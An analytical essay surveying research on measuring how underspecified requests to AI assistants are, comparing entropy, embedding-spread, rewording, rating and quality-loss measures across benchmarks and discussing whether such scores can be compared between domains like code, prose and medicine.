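A company that wants to know when its assistant should ask a question can accept most of these objections, because it cares about the answers its own system will give its own users. If the system would guess right, asking would waste the user's time, however many interpretations the request has. If a wrong guess would have serious consequences, a question may be worthwhile even when the request is almost clear.

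Experiments support this way of deciding when to ask. Dong and colleagues' assistant weighs expected improvement against a penalty for asking, as REVOIR does. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned method. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on household tasks where users had unstated preferences. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%.

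But these assistants have to estimate the losses, because they don't have the full request. REVOIR has a language model propose several things the user might want, give each a weight and score possible answers against them. The estimate is therefore only as good as that list and its weights, as with the methods that write out interpretations first.

A measured loss can also go out of date. Yang and colleagues' tests showed that an update can make a model worse at meeting omitted requirements, so a developer who relies on the current model's guesses would have to repeat the measurement with each new version.

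## Do the measures agree with one another and with human judgement?

Two measures can give the same request very different scores. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites programming tasks to make them ambiguous. One rewritten task is to find "the product of the digits" of a number. The original task was to multiply only the odd digits, so the right answer for 3526 is 15 rather than 180. A model would probably multiply all the digits every time. Measured by the consistency of the model's answers, the request would then seem perfectly clear, even though the quality loss would be very large. Most people would probably read the request as the model does, so a survey of users would also rate it as clear.

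Yang, Hu and colleagues built 5,216 ambiguous requests from 1,304 tasks and examined three kinds of measure. On average, all three detected the ambiguity. GPT-4's performance fell by more than 30%, and models often wrote incompatible programs for the same request. Models asked to spot the ambiguity flagged most of the ambiguous requests, but also too many clear ones. These averages don't show whether the requests on which performance fell most also produced the most varied programs.

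### Pairs of prompts with a known order

*Generation Space Size* compares measures on pairs of prompts where one clearly allows more answers than the other. Its benchmark, GSSBench, has 9,300 pairs in six families:

| Family | Pairs | Fewer answers | More answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | 500 | A poem about the moon | Anything except a poem about the moon |
| Factual questions | 500 | The fastest land animal | Any land animal |
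| Random choice | 500 | Pick one of two colors | Pick one of ten colors |
| Subset | 1,800 | An email about job opportunities | An email |
| Union | 3,000 | An idea for breakfast | An idea for breakfast or lunch |
| Intersection | 3,000 | An email in formal language | An email |

A measure gets a pair right if it gives the higher score to the prompt that allows more answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers tested eight measures on five small models, sampled ten answers to each prompt, and weighted the six families equally in the average. Three of the eight measures were versions of EigenScore, the measure of spread based on embeddings. The original version uses one token's embedding from one layer of the model, the second averages over many tokens and layers, and the third uses a separate model to embed the finished answers.

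| Model | Semantic entropy | Similarity of wording | EigenScore, original | EigenScore, averaged | EigenScore, separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B-Instruct | 54.6% | 66.5% | 53.5% | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.7% | 60.8% | 48.7% | 63.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 57.8% | 61.5% | 57.2% | 64.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.2% | 55.5% | 49.1% | 59.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 51.8% | 51.0% | 61.3% | 58.6% |

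The best result was about 75%, but the original EigenScore did little better than guessing, so EigenScore's success depends heavily on the choice of embeddings. Semantic entropy also stayed near 50% for most models, probably because ten emails usually form ten groups whether or not the prompt gives the topic.

A wrong ranking can be the fault of the measure or of the model. In the paper's terms, a score *f* relates to the true number of acceptable answers *G* like this:

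*f* = *G* + ε − δ

Here ε is the model's error, from considering too many or too few answers, and δ is the measure's error in capturing what the model considers. The researchers assume that ε is small when they compare measures, and that δ is small when they compare models. Accuracy was lower for Qwen3-8B than for Qwen3-0.6B on seven of the eight measures. The larger model may consider a less suitable range of answers, or the measures may work less well on it.

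Even a perfect score on GSSBench wouldn't show that a measure detects missing information. "Name a river" has thousands of acceptable answers but leaves nothing out if any river will do. A request with only two possible answers can still lack a full bit of information. In four of the six families, the request with more answers has them because the user explicitly accepts more, as with "breakfast or lunch". Only the subset and intersection families, which make up a third of the average, remove details that a user might care about.

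### Prompts that lead to trouble in conversation

The same researchers also tried the measures on RIFTS, a collection of prompts that do and do not need clarification. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues had built it from logs of real conversations with AI assistants for *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025). They used GPT-4o-mini to mark the turns where someone clarified, corrected or repeated something. They then trained a second model to predict such turns from the user's first message alone, and used its predictions to label which prompts need clarification. People checked only GPT-4o-mini's marking. Three of the paper's authors marked up ten conversations from each of three sources, reaching a kappa of 0.71 after discussion, and GPT-4o-mini matched their labels fairly well.

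The labels therefore predict trouble in a conversation, and that trouble can have causes other than an unclear request. For example, a user may correct an assistant that misread a clear instruction. A better assistant would have produced different logs and perhaps different labels.

*Generation Space Size* counts 871 of the 1,740 prompts as ambiguous, based on their labels. With the version of EigenScore that uses a separate model, these prompts had a significantly higher average score than the others for all five models. With semantic entropy, they did for two. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, was significantly lower for the ambiguous prompts on the three Qwen models, when it should have been higher.

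A significant difference between averages can still be too small to help with individual prompts. With two groups of about 870, the difference in standard deviations is roughly:

*d* = *t* × √(2/870)

For Llama and the averaged EigenScore, the test statistic *t* was 5.17, so *d* is about 0.25. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a random ambiguous prompt will score higher than a random clear one only 57% of the time. In the researchers' own classification test, labelling every prompt above a cut-off score as ambiguous was right 56.5% of the time, about as often as asking GPT-4o to classify the prompts (55.9%).

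Some of the mistakes are easy to understand. "Is water wet? (short answer only)" is labelled "ambiguous" but has one of the lowest scores, because ten very short answers can't differ much. "Please make some comment" has one of the highest scores.

The researchers also tested whether the measures predicted when a model would ask a clarifying question. Both of the newer EigenScore versions were significantly higher for prompts that led to at least one such question across ten replies. But a model that asks in some replies and answers in others produces varied replies for that reason alone, so EigenScore and question-asking would agree even if neither reflected how much the request left open. Llama asked clarifying questions on 14% of the ambiguous prompts, while Qwen3-8B did so on 44%.

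### Seven measures on plotting requests

İnan and colleagues tested their measures against human labels. They read 155 requests for chart-drawing code and marked three kinds of problem. A request could use words with several meanings, such as "grouped histogram", or it could leave out a setting, such as the position of the legend. It could also presuppose a default, as when a user asks for a blue plot without setting the color because blue is what the software uses anyway. They then scored the requests with seven measures:

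- One counts the function calls and settings that stay the same across several sampled programs. The fewer there are, the more ambiguous the request.
- Three estimate the excess error that a better wording would have avoided, working from the correct code, the finished chart or the tests.
- Two ask a model to rate the request's ambiguity from 1 to 10, with or without a written list of the three kinds of problem.
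- The last asks a model how uncertain it is about its own solution.

They compared the scores with the labels using AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen request with the problem scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect measure gives 1.

| Measure | Several meanings | Underspecification | Presupposition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
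| Constant calls and settings | 0.450 | 0.412 | 0.466 | 0.443 |
| Excess error, from code | 0.527 | 0.495 | 0.326 | 0.449 |
| Excess error, from chart | 0.597 | 0.450 | 0.451 | 0.499 |
| Excess error, from tests | 0.561 | 0.494 | 0.445 | 0.500 |
| Rating | 0.655 | 0.453 | 0.447 | 0.518 |
| Rating with written list | 0.585 | 0.530 | 0.622 | 0.579 |
| Model's own uncertainty | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.493 | 0.424 |

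For underspecification, the measures score from 0.40 to 0.53. About 65 of the 155 requests had this label, so random guessing would score between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of such tests. Six of the seven measures fall within that range, and the seventh is just below it. The 0.622 for presupposition is no more convincing, because only about ten requests had that label and random guessing could easily reach 0.65. The strongest evidence that any measure works is the plain rating's 0.655 for words with several meanings, but one good result among 21 could be luck.

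İnan and colleagues describe the outcome more favorably, writing that their metrics "can predict ambiguity categories" and agree with the labels better than standard measures of uncertainty. The second claim is true of the averages in the table, but the only standard measure it includes is the model's own uncertainty, which did worse than chance. They also defined a measure based on how much sampled programs differ, but give no AUC for it.

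The labels are uncertain too. İnan and colleagues labelled the requests themselves, and they agreed only moderately on a sample of 25, with a kappa of 0.587. If two labellers each make random mistakes at the same rate *e*, and the two labels are about equally common, then kappa is (1 − 2*e*)², so here each labeller would be wrong about 12% of the time. A perfect measure would still reach an AUC of about 0.88 against such labels, so random labelling mistakes can't explain a score of 0.53.

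The definition of underspecification may explain more. The labellers counted a request as underspecified if, for example, the reference code set a transparency level that the request didn't mention. A model that sees only the request can't know that the code set one. A request with a vague word but no missing setting doesn't count as underspecified in this column, so a measure that detects ambiguity in general scores worse for flagging it.

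### Asking a model directly

A model's own rating needs the least computation of any measure, since it takes one call and no sampling. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside repeated answers and rewording in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*. They used two sets of text questions and two sets of questions about pictures, with each question labelled as ambiguous or clear. For the rating, they asked the model whether the question was ambiguous and used the probability of "yes" as the score. The table shows the average AUC over the four sets.

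| Measure | Qwen models | Llama and InternVL | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.488 | 0.531 | 0.575 |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers | 0.534 | 0.578 | 0.540 |
| Another measure of spread, same ten answers | 0.556 | 0.588 | 0.557 |
| That measure with rewording added | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.635 |

The ratings varied greatly between models. On AQuA, one of the picture sets, Gemma's ratings had an AUC of 0.719, but a small Qwen model's had an AUC of 0.359, so the Qwen model tended to rate clear questions as more ambiguous than the ambiguous ones.

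Whether a detector labels a question ambiguous also depends on its cut-off. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee and colleagues ran several detectors on the same factual questions with the same model, Qwen2.5-14B. One detector used the entropy of the model's answers, and another had the model answer each question and then judge whether the question was ambiguous. Their published scores imply that the entropy detector flagged about 99% of the questions and the other about a quarter, so the two disagreed on roughly three quarters of them. Much of this disagreement comes from a poor cut-off for entropy, but an assistant needs a cut-off to decide when to ask for clarification.

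A written definition helps models rate requests. It raised İnan and colleagues' average from 0.518 to 0.579. Lee and colleagues got their best results from prompting when the prompt explained their four classes of question, in a test that also included malformed queries and gave the model background documents where available. But the people who labelled the questions had followed the same definitions, so higher agreement shows that the model can apply the definitions without showing that they capture what users want.

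A model's rating can also fail to match its behavior. *Knowing but Not Showing* found that giving models retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask about questions they could recognize as ambiguous. Most of the models in these tests are small, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may rate requests better.

### What rewording adds

The last two rows in the table above use the same measure of spread, so the difference between them comes from the rewording and any difference in the number of answers. Chen and colleagues reworded the questions with fixed rules, such as swapping a word for a synonym, adding "Hey so" at the start or turning "Who" into "Which person". They didn't use a language model to write the paraphrases because those paraphrases might keep only one interpretation of the question. In a test on AQuA, model-written paraphrases made the answers to ambiguous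 questions less varied than with no rewording, and the AUC fell from 0.708 to 0.637. In studies of prompt sensitivity, a model's paraphrases may therefore remove the gap the researcher wants to detect.

The advantage of rule-based rewording varied by dataset. On AQuA, its AUC was between 0.75 and 0.79. On AmbigQA questions, which came with a Wikipedia passage, its AUC was 0.63 with one model and close to 0.5 with the other two. Chen and colleagues suggest that the passage led the model to the same interpretation however they worded the question.

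An analysis of errors on AQuA shows that rewording a question has the same weaknesses as repeatedly sampling answers to it. Gemma missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions. For at least 69 of these, it gave no more than two different answers across all the wordings, which looks like semantic collapse. Of the 46 clear questions it wrongly flagged as ambiguous, 22 involved counting objects, which the model may simply have found hard.

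A follow-up experiment by Chen and colleagues gives more evidence that difficulty affects the scores. They showed a small Qwen model how its answers had changed with the wording, then asked it to answer again. On AmbigQA, accuracy rose by 14.3 points for ambiguous questions and 18.1 points for clear ones. Unstable answers were at least as useful for finding clear questions the model could answer better as for finding ambiguous ones.

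### Which measures have faced the same requests

The table shows which kinds of measure researchers have applied to the same requests. A dash means none of the studies described so far made the comparison.

| | Listed interpretations | Rewording | Disagreement between users | Clarifying questions | Quality loss | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
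| Listed interpretations | | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Rewording | | | – | – | – | Yes |
| Disagreement between users | | | | – | – | – |
| Clarifying questions | | | | | Yes | Yes |
| Quality loss | | | | | | Yes |

In some of these comparisons, the measures clearly conflicted. Counting clarifying questions and measuring quality loss gave conflicting results in *AM-Bench*, where agents rarely asked about missing constraints even though those omissions reduced success the most. Comparing repeated answers also gave different results from measuring quality loss in Richter and Papadakis's experiments, where many programs that failed the tests behaved alike.

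Most of the other comparisons score each measure against labels, which is weak evidence of whether the measures agree with each other. Suppose two measures each classify 60% of requests correctly. They agree on every request if they make the same mistakes, but on only 20% if their mistakes overlap as little as possible.

None of these studies compares disagreement between users with another measure or with human judgement, although it comes closest to measuring the entropy of users' wishes. The human judgements are mostly experts' opinions on whether a question is ambiguous. An expert can see that "Summarise this report" doesn't specify who the summary is for, without knowing whether 40% or 95% of users want a short summary for experts. A measure could therefore match the experts' labels perfectly and still give the wrong entropy.

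Agreement between two measures would be good evidence that a request is underspecified if the measures had different weaknesses. If a request scored high both on the spread of a model's answers and on disagreement between users, the model's ignorance would be an unlikely explanation, because it can't affect what users want. Measures based on repeated answers and on rewording support each other much less, since both depend on how one model answers. If half the variance in each score came from how hard the question is and the rest from unrelated noise, the two scores would have a correlation of 0.5, even though neither contained any information about what the request left out.

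Comparing changes in the scores would cancel out most of the effect of difficulty. A researcher could delete one detail from each of many full requests and check whether the requests that rose most on one measure also rose most on the other. Semantic collapse could still prevent a rise on either measure.

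## Can scores be compared between domains with different kinds of output?

A company that runs one assistant for programmers, writers and doctors might want a single score for how much a request leaves open, and one cut-off above which the assistant asks a question. This works only if a score of 1.5 means the same thing for a program, a poem and a prescription.

Comparisons between scores come in three strengths. The weakest only ranks requests by how much they leave open. A stronger one compares differences, such as whether not specifying a summary's reader leaves more open than not specifying its length. The strongest compares ratios, such as whether one request is twice as underspecified as another. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by which of these comparisons they support. *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of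 Philosophy, gives standard examples. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness, but its steps aren't equal. Degrees Celsius are equal steps, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero is arbitrary. The Kelvin scale has a true zero, so it supports ratios too.

### What each measure supports

The entropy of users' wishes has a true zero and a fixed unit, so ratios of bits make sense. A request with 4 bits of entropy has twice the entropy of one with 2 bits, but four times the effective number of interpretations (16 versus 4). "Twice as underspecified" is therefore ambiguous unless it's clear whether it refers to entropy or to the effective number of interpretations.

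Even the order of two requests can depend on the formula. The effective number belongs to a family of measures, the Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare types. The version used so far has the setting *q* = 1. With *q* = 2, the Hill number is one divided by the chance that two random users want the same thing, so rare wishes count for less. Suppose 60% of the people who send some other request want the same answer, and the remaining 40% divide evenly among 40 rare wishes:

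| Request | Entropy | Effective number, *q* = 1 | Effective number, *q* = 2 | Two users disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this report" | 1.85 bits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 70% |
| Request with 40 rare wishes | 3.10 bits | 8.6 | 2.7 | 64% |

The second request is far more underspecified when measured by entropy, but the summary request is more underspecified when measured by disagreement between users. The example gives every user's wish exactly, so this difference doesn't come from measurement error. It arises because the two formulas give different weight to people with unusual wishes.

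The next table gives the strongest comparison that each measure seems to support, judging by the experiments described so far.

| Measure | Within one domain | Between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of users' wishes | Ratios, for lists made by the same rules | Ratios, if the lists are equally detailed |
| Spread of repeated answers | Rough order, for one model and one setup | None |
| Listed interpretations | Rough order, for one model and one way of listing | None, unless the lists and grouping rules match |
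| Prompt sensitivity | Rough order, for one set of rewordings | None |
| Disagreement between users | Ratios, for the same number and kind of options | Ratios, if the options are equally detailed |
| Clarifying turns | Differences, if the questions are equally hard | None, unless the questions match |
| Quality loss | Differences in points on one scoring scheme | None, without an exchange rate between schemes |

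The measures that support only a rough order depend heavily on the model, and researchers have seldom tested them for anything stronger. *Generation Space Size* checks only whether a measure puts two prompts in the right order, because the true number of good answers to an open-ended prompt is hard to establish. It could have checked ratios for prompts that ask the model to pick from a list of either two or ten items, but it tested only order there too. Accuracy also varied with the kind of prompt. Llama-8B's scores separated a request for a poem about the moon from one for "anything that is not a poem about the moon", but did poorly on the lists of two and ten. Qwen3-4B's scores did well on the lists and poorly on factual questions.

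Clarifying questions differ in difficulty, as they did for clinical notes and diagnosis codes, so counts of clarifying turns are not easy to compare between domains, even though they have a natural unit.

### What counts as a different answer

An analyst can raise the entropy of users' wishes by splitting interpretations. Dividing each of the four kinds of summary into four equally common formats (paragraphs, bullet points, a table and slides) adds 2 bits, raising the entropy from 1.85 to 3.85 bits. The summary request will then look far more underspecified than a programming request measured with tests that ignore how the code is laid out.

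Dividing the entropy by its largest possible value, as Ilia and Aziz do when they predict errors, doesn't solve the problem:

| Request | Entropy | Largest possible | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, four interpretations | 1.85 bits | 2 bits | 0.92 |
| Summary, with four formats of each | 3.85 bits | 4 bits | 0.96 |
| Request with two equally likely interpretations | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1.00 |

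Normalization reduces the effect of the extra formats. But it gives the request with two interpretations a higher score than either version of the summary request, even though one yes-or-no question would settle which interpretation was meant.

Another approach is to replace the yes-or-no rule with degrees of similarity. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) studies diversity measures that don't change when someone merges two identical types, and that fall as types become more similar. The Vendi score is the entropy of the eigenvalues of a similarity table, converted to an effective number. If the four formats of a summary have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and different kinds of summary have a similarity of 0, splitting by format adds only 0.29 bits instead of 2. If the formats have a similarity of 0.5, it adds 1.55 bits. The analyst still has to decide how similar a table and a set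 of bullet points are, and a similarity of 0.95 between two summaries may mean something quite different from 0.95 between two programs.

Existing tools for comparing answers are unreliable even for simple facts. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested several on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. General-purpose embeddings gave contradictory answers an average similarity of 0.91. An entailment model gave pairs of correct answers an average score of only 0.29 when one was much longer than the other. Hoche and colleagues then trained a replacement that takes the question into account and used it with existing uncertainty formulas. The replacement improved detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 settings, and their best version reached an average AUC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the best older method.

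This suggests that a better equivalence rule can help more than a new formula. But Hoche and colleagues trained their rule on the assumption that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. That assumption works for "What is the capital of France?", but for "What is the capital of Georgia?" the rule would put Tbilisi and Atlanta in one group. Summaries also have no single fact to compare.

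### Three sets of programming tasks

Scores can be hard to compare even when the equivalence rule stays the same. Richter and Papadakis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three sets of underspecified Python tasks and judged every program by how it behaved on tests. The table shows how much ten programs for the same task differed and how much missing information lowered the share of tasks solved on the first try. The last two columns express this drop in other ways.

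| Task set | Inconsistency | Solved with the original text | Drop in points | Drop as share of original | Rise in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 22.2% | 30.8% | 2.3 | 7.5% | 3% |
| MBPP, ambiguous | 15.8% | 79.7% | 35.7 | 44.8% | 176% |
| HumanEval | 2.7% | 92.9% | 5.0 | 5.4% | 70% |

By inconsistency, LiveCodeBench is the most underspecified set, followed by MBPP and then HumanEval. By points lost, the order is MBPP, HumanEval, LiveCodeBench. Dividing the loss by the original score swaps the last two, because LiveCodeBench's loss of 2.3 points is a larger share of its original 30.8 than HumanEval's loss of 5.0 is of 92.9. Measuring the relative rise in failures puts HumanEval back above LiveCodeBench, because Claude had failed so few HumanEval tasks to begin with.

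The ranking of LiveCodeBench and HumanEval by quality loss is unreliable. The drops amount to about four tasks out of 182 and eight out of 164, so the difference could be due to chance. The reversal between LiveCodeBench and MBPP is much too large to be due to chance, and the difficulty of contest problems probably explains it. These comparisons all used short Python tasks, the same model and the same kind of test. Comparing Python with poetry would also change the equivalence rule and the scoring.

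Research on a related quality, specificity (the amount and exactness of detail in a sentence), provides better evidence about different kinds of text. In *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation*, D'Antonio, Townsend and Manias (2026) ran two automatic scorers, both using a scale from 0 to 1, on Wikipedia and three collections of software documentation.

| Text | Average, SpeciTeller | Average, second scorer | Rank correlation on the same sentences |
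|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| GitHub documentation | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Ansible documentation | 0.43 | 0.37 | −0.07 |
| Python reference | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

SpeciTeller rated Wikipedia as much more specific than the GitHub pages, while the other scorer rated the GitHub pages as slightly more specific. On the GitHub and Ansible sentences, the two scorers' rankings were almost unrelated. D'Antonio and colleagues removed web addresses and leftover formatting, then adjusted for sentence length. Both steps changed the gaps between the collections, but neither made the two scorers agree.

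One reason is that SpeciTeller's score correlates with different features in different texts. Its correlation with sentence length was 0.75 on Wikipedia but 0.24 on the Python reference. The second scorer may also have contributed, because the version that D'Antonio and colleagues could run scored below the published results on its developers' test data. SpeciTeller did better within individual collections, with rank correlations with human ratings of 0.72 for 40 GitHub sentences and 0.48 for 40 Ansible sentences. It therefore seems to order sentences of one kind reasonably well, but its averages for different kinds of text are hard to interpret.

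Semantic entropy has the same kind of problem. *Towards Transparent AI Grading* (2025) compared the semantic entropy of a language model's grading with how much human graders disagreed about the same work. The strength of the relationship differed significantly between school subjects, although the subject explained only about 8.5% of the variation in it. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found that the correlation between semantic entropy and measures of varied wording changed from one set of creative tasks to another. It argues that this isn't a flaw in semantic entropy, which is meant to capture different ideas rather than different words. That seems right, but it also means there is no fixed way to convert between semantic entropy and those measures.

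Some cut-offs carry over from one dataset to another. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tuned cut-offs for detecting false claims on one dataset and applied them to another. For scorers that judge one claim at a time, the gap in performance was at most 0.028. Moving a cut-off from one scorer to another on the same dataset worked much worse. A company could reasonably try one cut-off on similar factual text, as long as it keeps the same scorer. The result doesn't show that the cut-off would also work for code.

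### Proposals for a common scale

One proposal is to ignore the outputs and measure uncertainty about the user's intent in bits. The unit is the same in every domain, and the score doesn't depend on the model's abilities. But the list of possible intents may come from treatment guidelines for a medical request and from an analyst's imagination for a poem, so one list may be more detailed than the other.

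Another proposal is to report the percentage of quality that an answer loses compared with the answer to the full request. This percentage depends on what a quality score of zero means, so it is comparable between domains only if zero means the same thing in each. Suppose a report scores 80 with the full request and 60 with the reduced one, a loss of 25%. If a well-written report on the wrong subject would still score 40, only 40 of the 80 points depended on understanding the request. Measured against those 40 points, the 20-point loss is 50%.

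In medicine, a wrong answer can also be worse than none. If a correct prescription is worth 1, no prescription 0 and a wrong one −4, an assistant that guesses correctly 70% of the time averages −0.5, a loss of 150% of the value of a correct prescription. A poem that isn't what the user wanted is unlikely to be worse than no poem. Quality can also have several dimensions, such as coverage and citation accuracy. Wen and colleagues define a separate loss for each, and combining these losses into one percentage requires weights.

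Ta and colleagues measured normalized regret, an assistant's shortfall as a share of the possible gain from asking questions, in two domains. On factual questions, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.74 and Qwen 3.5 Flash 0.75. On finding the product a shopper wanted, they scored 0.99 and 1.07, about what an assistant would score by answering immediately. The score measures the assistant's questioning, so the higher numbers don't show that shopping requests are more underspecified. Ta and colleagues also count a shopping conversation as successful only if the assistant settles on the one hidden product. A real shopper might be happy with either of two cameras, so the score may treat an open-ended request as an underspecified one.

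Ranking requests within each domain avoids the need for a common unit. A hospital and a software company could each have their assistants ask clarifying questions about the most underspecified 10% of requests. This is a sensible way to allocate a limited number of questions, but ranks don't show how underspecified each request is. If nearly every medical request leaves out something important and nearly every programming request is clear, the median request in each domain still gets the same rank. A request's rank also rises if the company adds a thousand clear requests to the collection, even though the request itself hasn't changed.

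Shared reference requests could link the scales of two domains, much as freezing and boiling water link Celsius and Fahrenheit. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used a similar method to compare the difficulty of test questions in different languages. They gave 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages to 102 language models, and general-knowledge questions in seven languages to 103 models. The simplest of their formulas for the chance that a model answers correctly is:

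P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. Dhar and colleagues fitted the formula separately for each language. They linked each language to English using anchor questions, the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages. They could then check whether any other question had become easier or harder than expected from the anchors.

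The mathematics problems' order of difficulty was moderately stable across languages, scoring 0.54 on a scale from roughly 0 for chance to 1 for identical rankings. Their ranking by how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones was much less stable, at 0.19. Each problem was supposed to be the same in every language, so these results suggest caution in linking scores for code with scores for prose, where no such translations exist.

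If translation makes every question harder by the same amount, the anchors become harder too, and the method removes the shift. Dhar and colleagues wanted this because they were looking for individual questions that had changed. But someone who asks whether medical requests are more underspecified than programming requests wants to measure that shift. They therefore need evidence other than the scores that the reference requests used as anchors are equally underspecified.

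Researchers could make requests in two domains equally underspecified by assigning what participants want. They could tell 40% of the participants in a study to want one kind of program, 30% another, 20% a third and 10% a fourth, and have them all send the same short request. They could do the same with four kinds of poem. Each request would then leave 1.85 bits open by design. Researchers could also use requests that allow two kinds of output. For example, a request for the rating of each hotel in a database could be answered with a query or a written list, and the user's intent would be the same either way. *Measurement in Science* describes a related idea from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who warned against assuming that a quantity such as length stays the same when a new method extends it to a new domain. He wanted experiments to check this where the old and new methods overlap.

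### How many bits does a good enough answer need?

The most promising common scale comes from rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that *Deciding What to Learn* (2021) traces to a 1959 paper by Claude Shannon. It deals with how many bits someone needs to get a result of a stated quality, rather than a perfect one:

R(*D*) = min I(*X*; *X̂*), with an average loss of at most *D*

For a request, *X* is what the user wants, *X̂* is the answer, and I is the mutual information between them. The minimum is over all ways of choosing an answer that keep the average loss within the limit *D*. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) applies the same function to decisions, to find how much decision quality must fall when the decision-maker has only coarse information.

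Suppose a summary is good enough if it scores at least 0.5 on the earlier scale, meaning it gets the reader or the length right. A short summary for experts then serves everyone except the 10% of users who want a long one for lay readers. An assistant that aims to serve 90% of users can therefore write that summary without learning any of the 1.85 bits the request leaves out.

If the aim is a high average value instead, the fewest bits that could be enough are:

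| Average value of the summary | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 1.27 |
| 1.00 | 1.85 |

Getting from 0.90 to a perfect 1.00 takes about as much information as getting from 0.65 to 0.90. These amounts are minimums, and *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) points out that a given number of bits doesn't guarantee the best result possible with that many. For example, asking who will read the summary raises the average value to 0.80, but the reply carries 0.88 bits, more than twice the minimum needed to reach that value.

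This scale solves the problem of the four formats. If users don't care whether they get paragraphs or slides, neither choice causes a loss, so the assistant needs no bits to choose between them. The analyst can therefore split the list of formats more finely without changing the result.

The difficulty is then in defining loss. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) says that this choice greatly affects the rate-distortion function and reflects what quality means in a particular application. For example, a medical request might have four possible treatments, which are right for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of patients. The entropy is again 1.85 bits. But if a partly right treatment is worth nothing, an assistant that aims to serve 90% of patients needs at least 1.22 bits, compared with none for the summaries. The difference is reasonable because it reflects how useful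 a partly right answer is in each case. However, two analysts who disagree about that usefulness will get different results for the same request.

### Testing whether a score means the same thing in two domains

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give one questionnaire to people in different countries. Scores from two groups are comparable only if the questionnaire measures the same thing in both, a property that they call measurement invariance. A simple model of a score makes clear what this requires:

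score = α + β*u* + noise

For requests, *u* is the true amount of underspecification, α is the average score of a fully specified request, and β is how much the score rises for each additional bit of *u*. Each domain may have its own α and β.

There are three levels of invariance. At the lowest, the same indicators measure the same quality in every group. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a health questionnaire, says that scores can't be compared without this level. The next level requires equal slopes (β). According to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of the European Social Survey, a one-unit increase then has the same meaning in every group. The highest level also requires equal starting points (α).

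Suppose that a measure based on repeated answers has β = 0.5 for both programs and emails, but α = 0.2 for programs and 1.5 for emails, because emails differ in wording even when the request is complete. A programming request that leaves out 2 bits then scores 0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.2, while a complete request for an email scores 1.5, so the scores put the requests in the wrong order. But leaving out one more bit raises either score by 0.5, so a researcher could still compare the effects of removing information. Differences in score can therefore be comparable between domains even when order isn't, although order is the easiest thing to establish within one domain.

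Removing a detail may also raise scores by different amounts in different domains. If models settle on one interpretation more often in medicine than in programming, the score will rise less for a medical request.

A cross-domain test could use requests with assigned wishes, so that researchers know *u* in advance. They would need many requests in each domain, with *u* ranging from zero to several bits. They could then plot the scores against *u* and compare the two domains' lines. They would have to repeat the test with several models, since changing the model can change both α and β. None of the studies of underspecification described so far includes such a test.

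*Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of bias scores in different languages, measures a noise floor, which is the difference that the same procedure produces when the language stays the same. For underspecification, researchers could split the programming requests into two random halves and compare their scores before comparing programs with poems. A gap between programs and poems would mean little if the two halves differed by as much.

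The other check is whether the score correlates more closely with missing information than with difficulty. Giving scores in different domains the same name doesn't guarantee that they do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, agreed with each other as closely as benchmarks of the same ability did.

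### Choices that measurement can't settle

A score could pass all these tests and still not show for which of two requests a clarifying question is more important. Suppose a request for a poem has four equally likely interpretations, so an assistant that guesses is wrong 75% of the time. Suppose also that a request for a prescription has one interpretation that is right for 99% of patients, so an assistant that assumes it is wrong 1% of the time. The poem request leaves out 2 bits of information and the prescription request only 0.08.

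If a wrong prescription is as bad as 50 wrong poems, the expected loss is 0.75 for the poem and 0.5 for the prescription. If it is as bad as 100 wrong poems, the prescription's expected loss is 1, which is higher than the poem's. The two losses are equal when a wrong prescription is as bad as 75 wrong poems. Experiments on language models cannot determine how many wrong poems are as bad as one wrong prescription.

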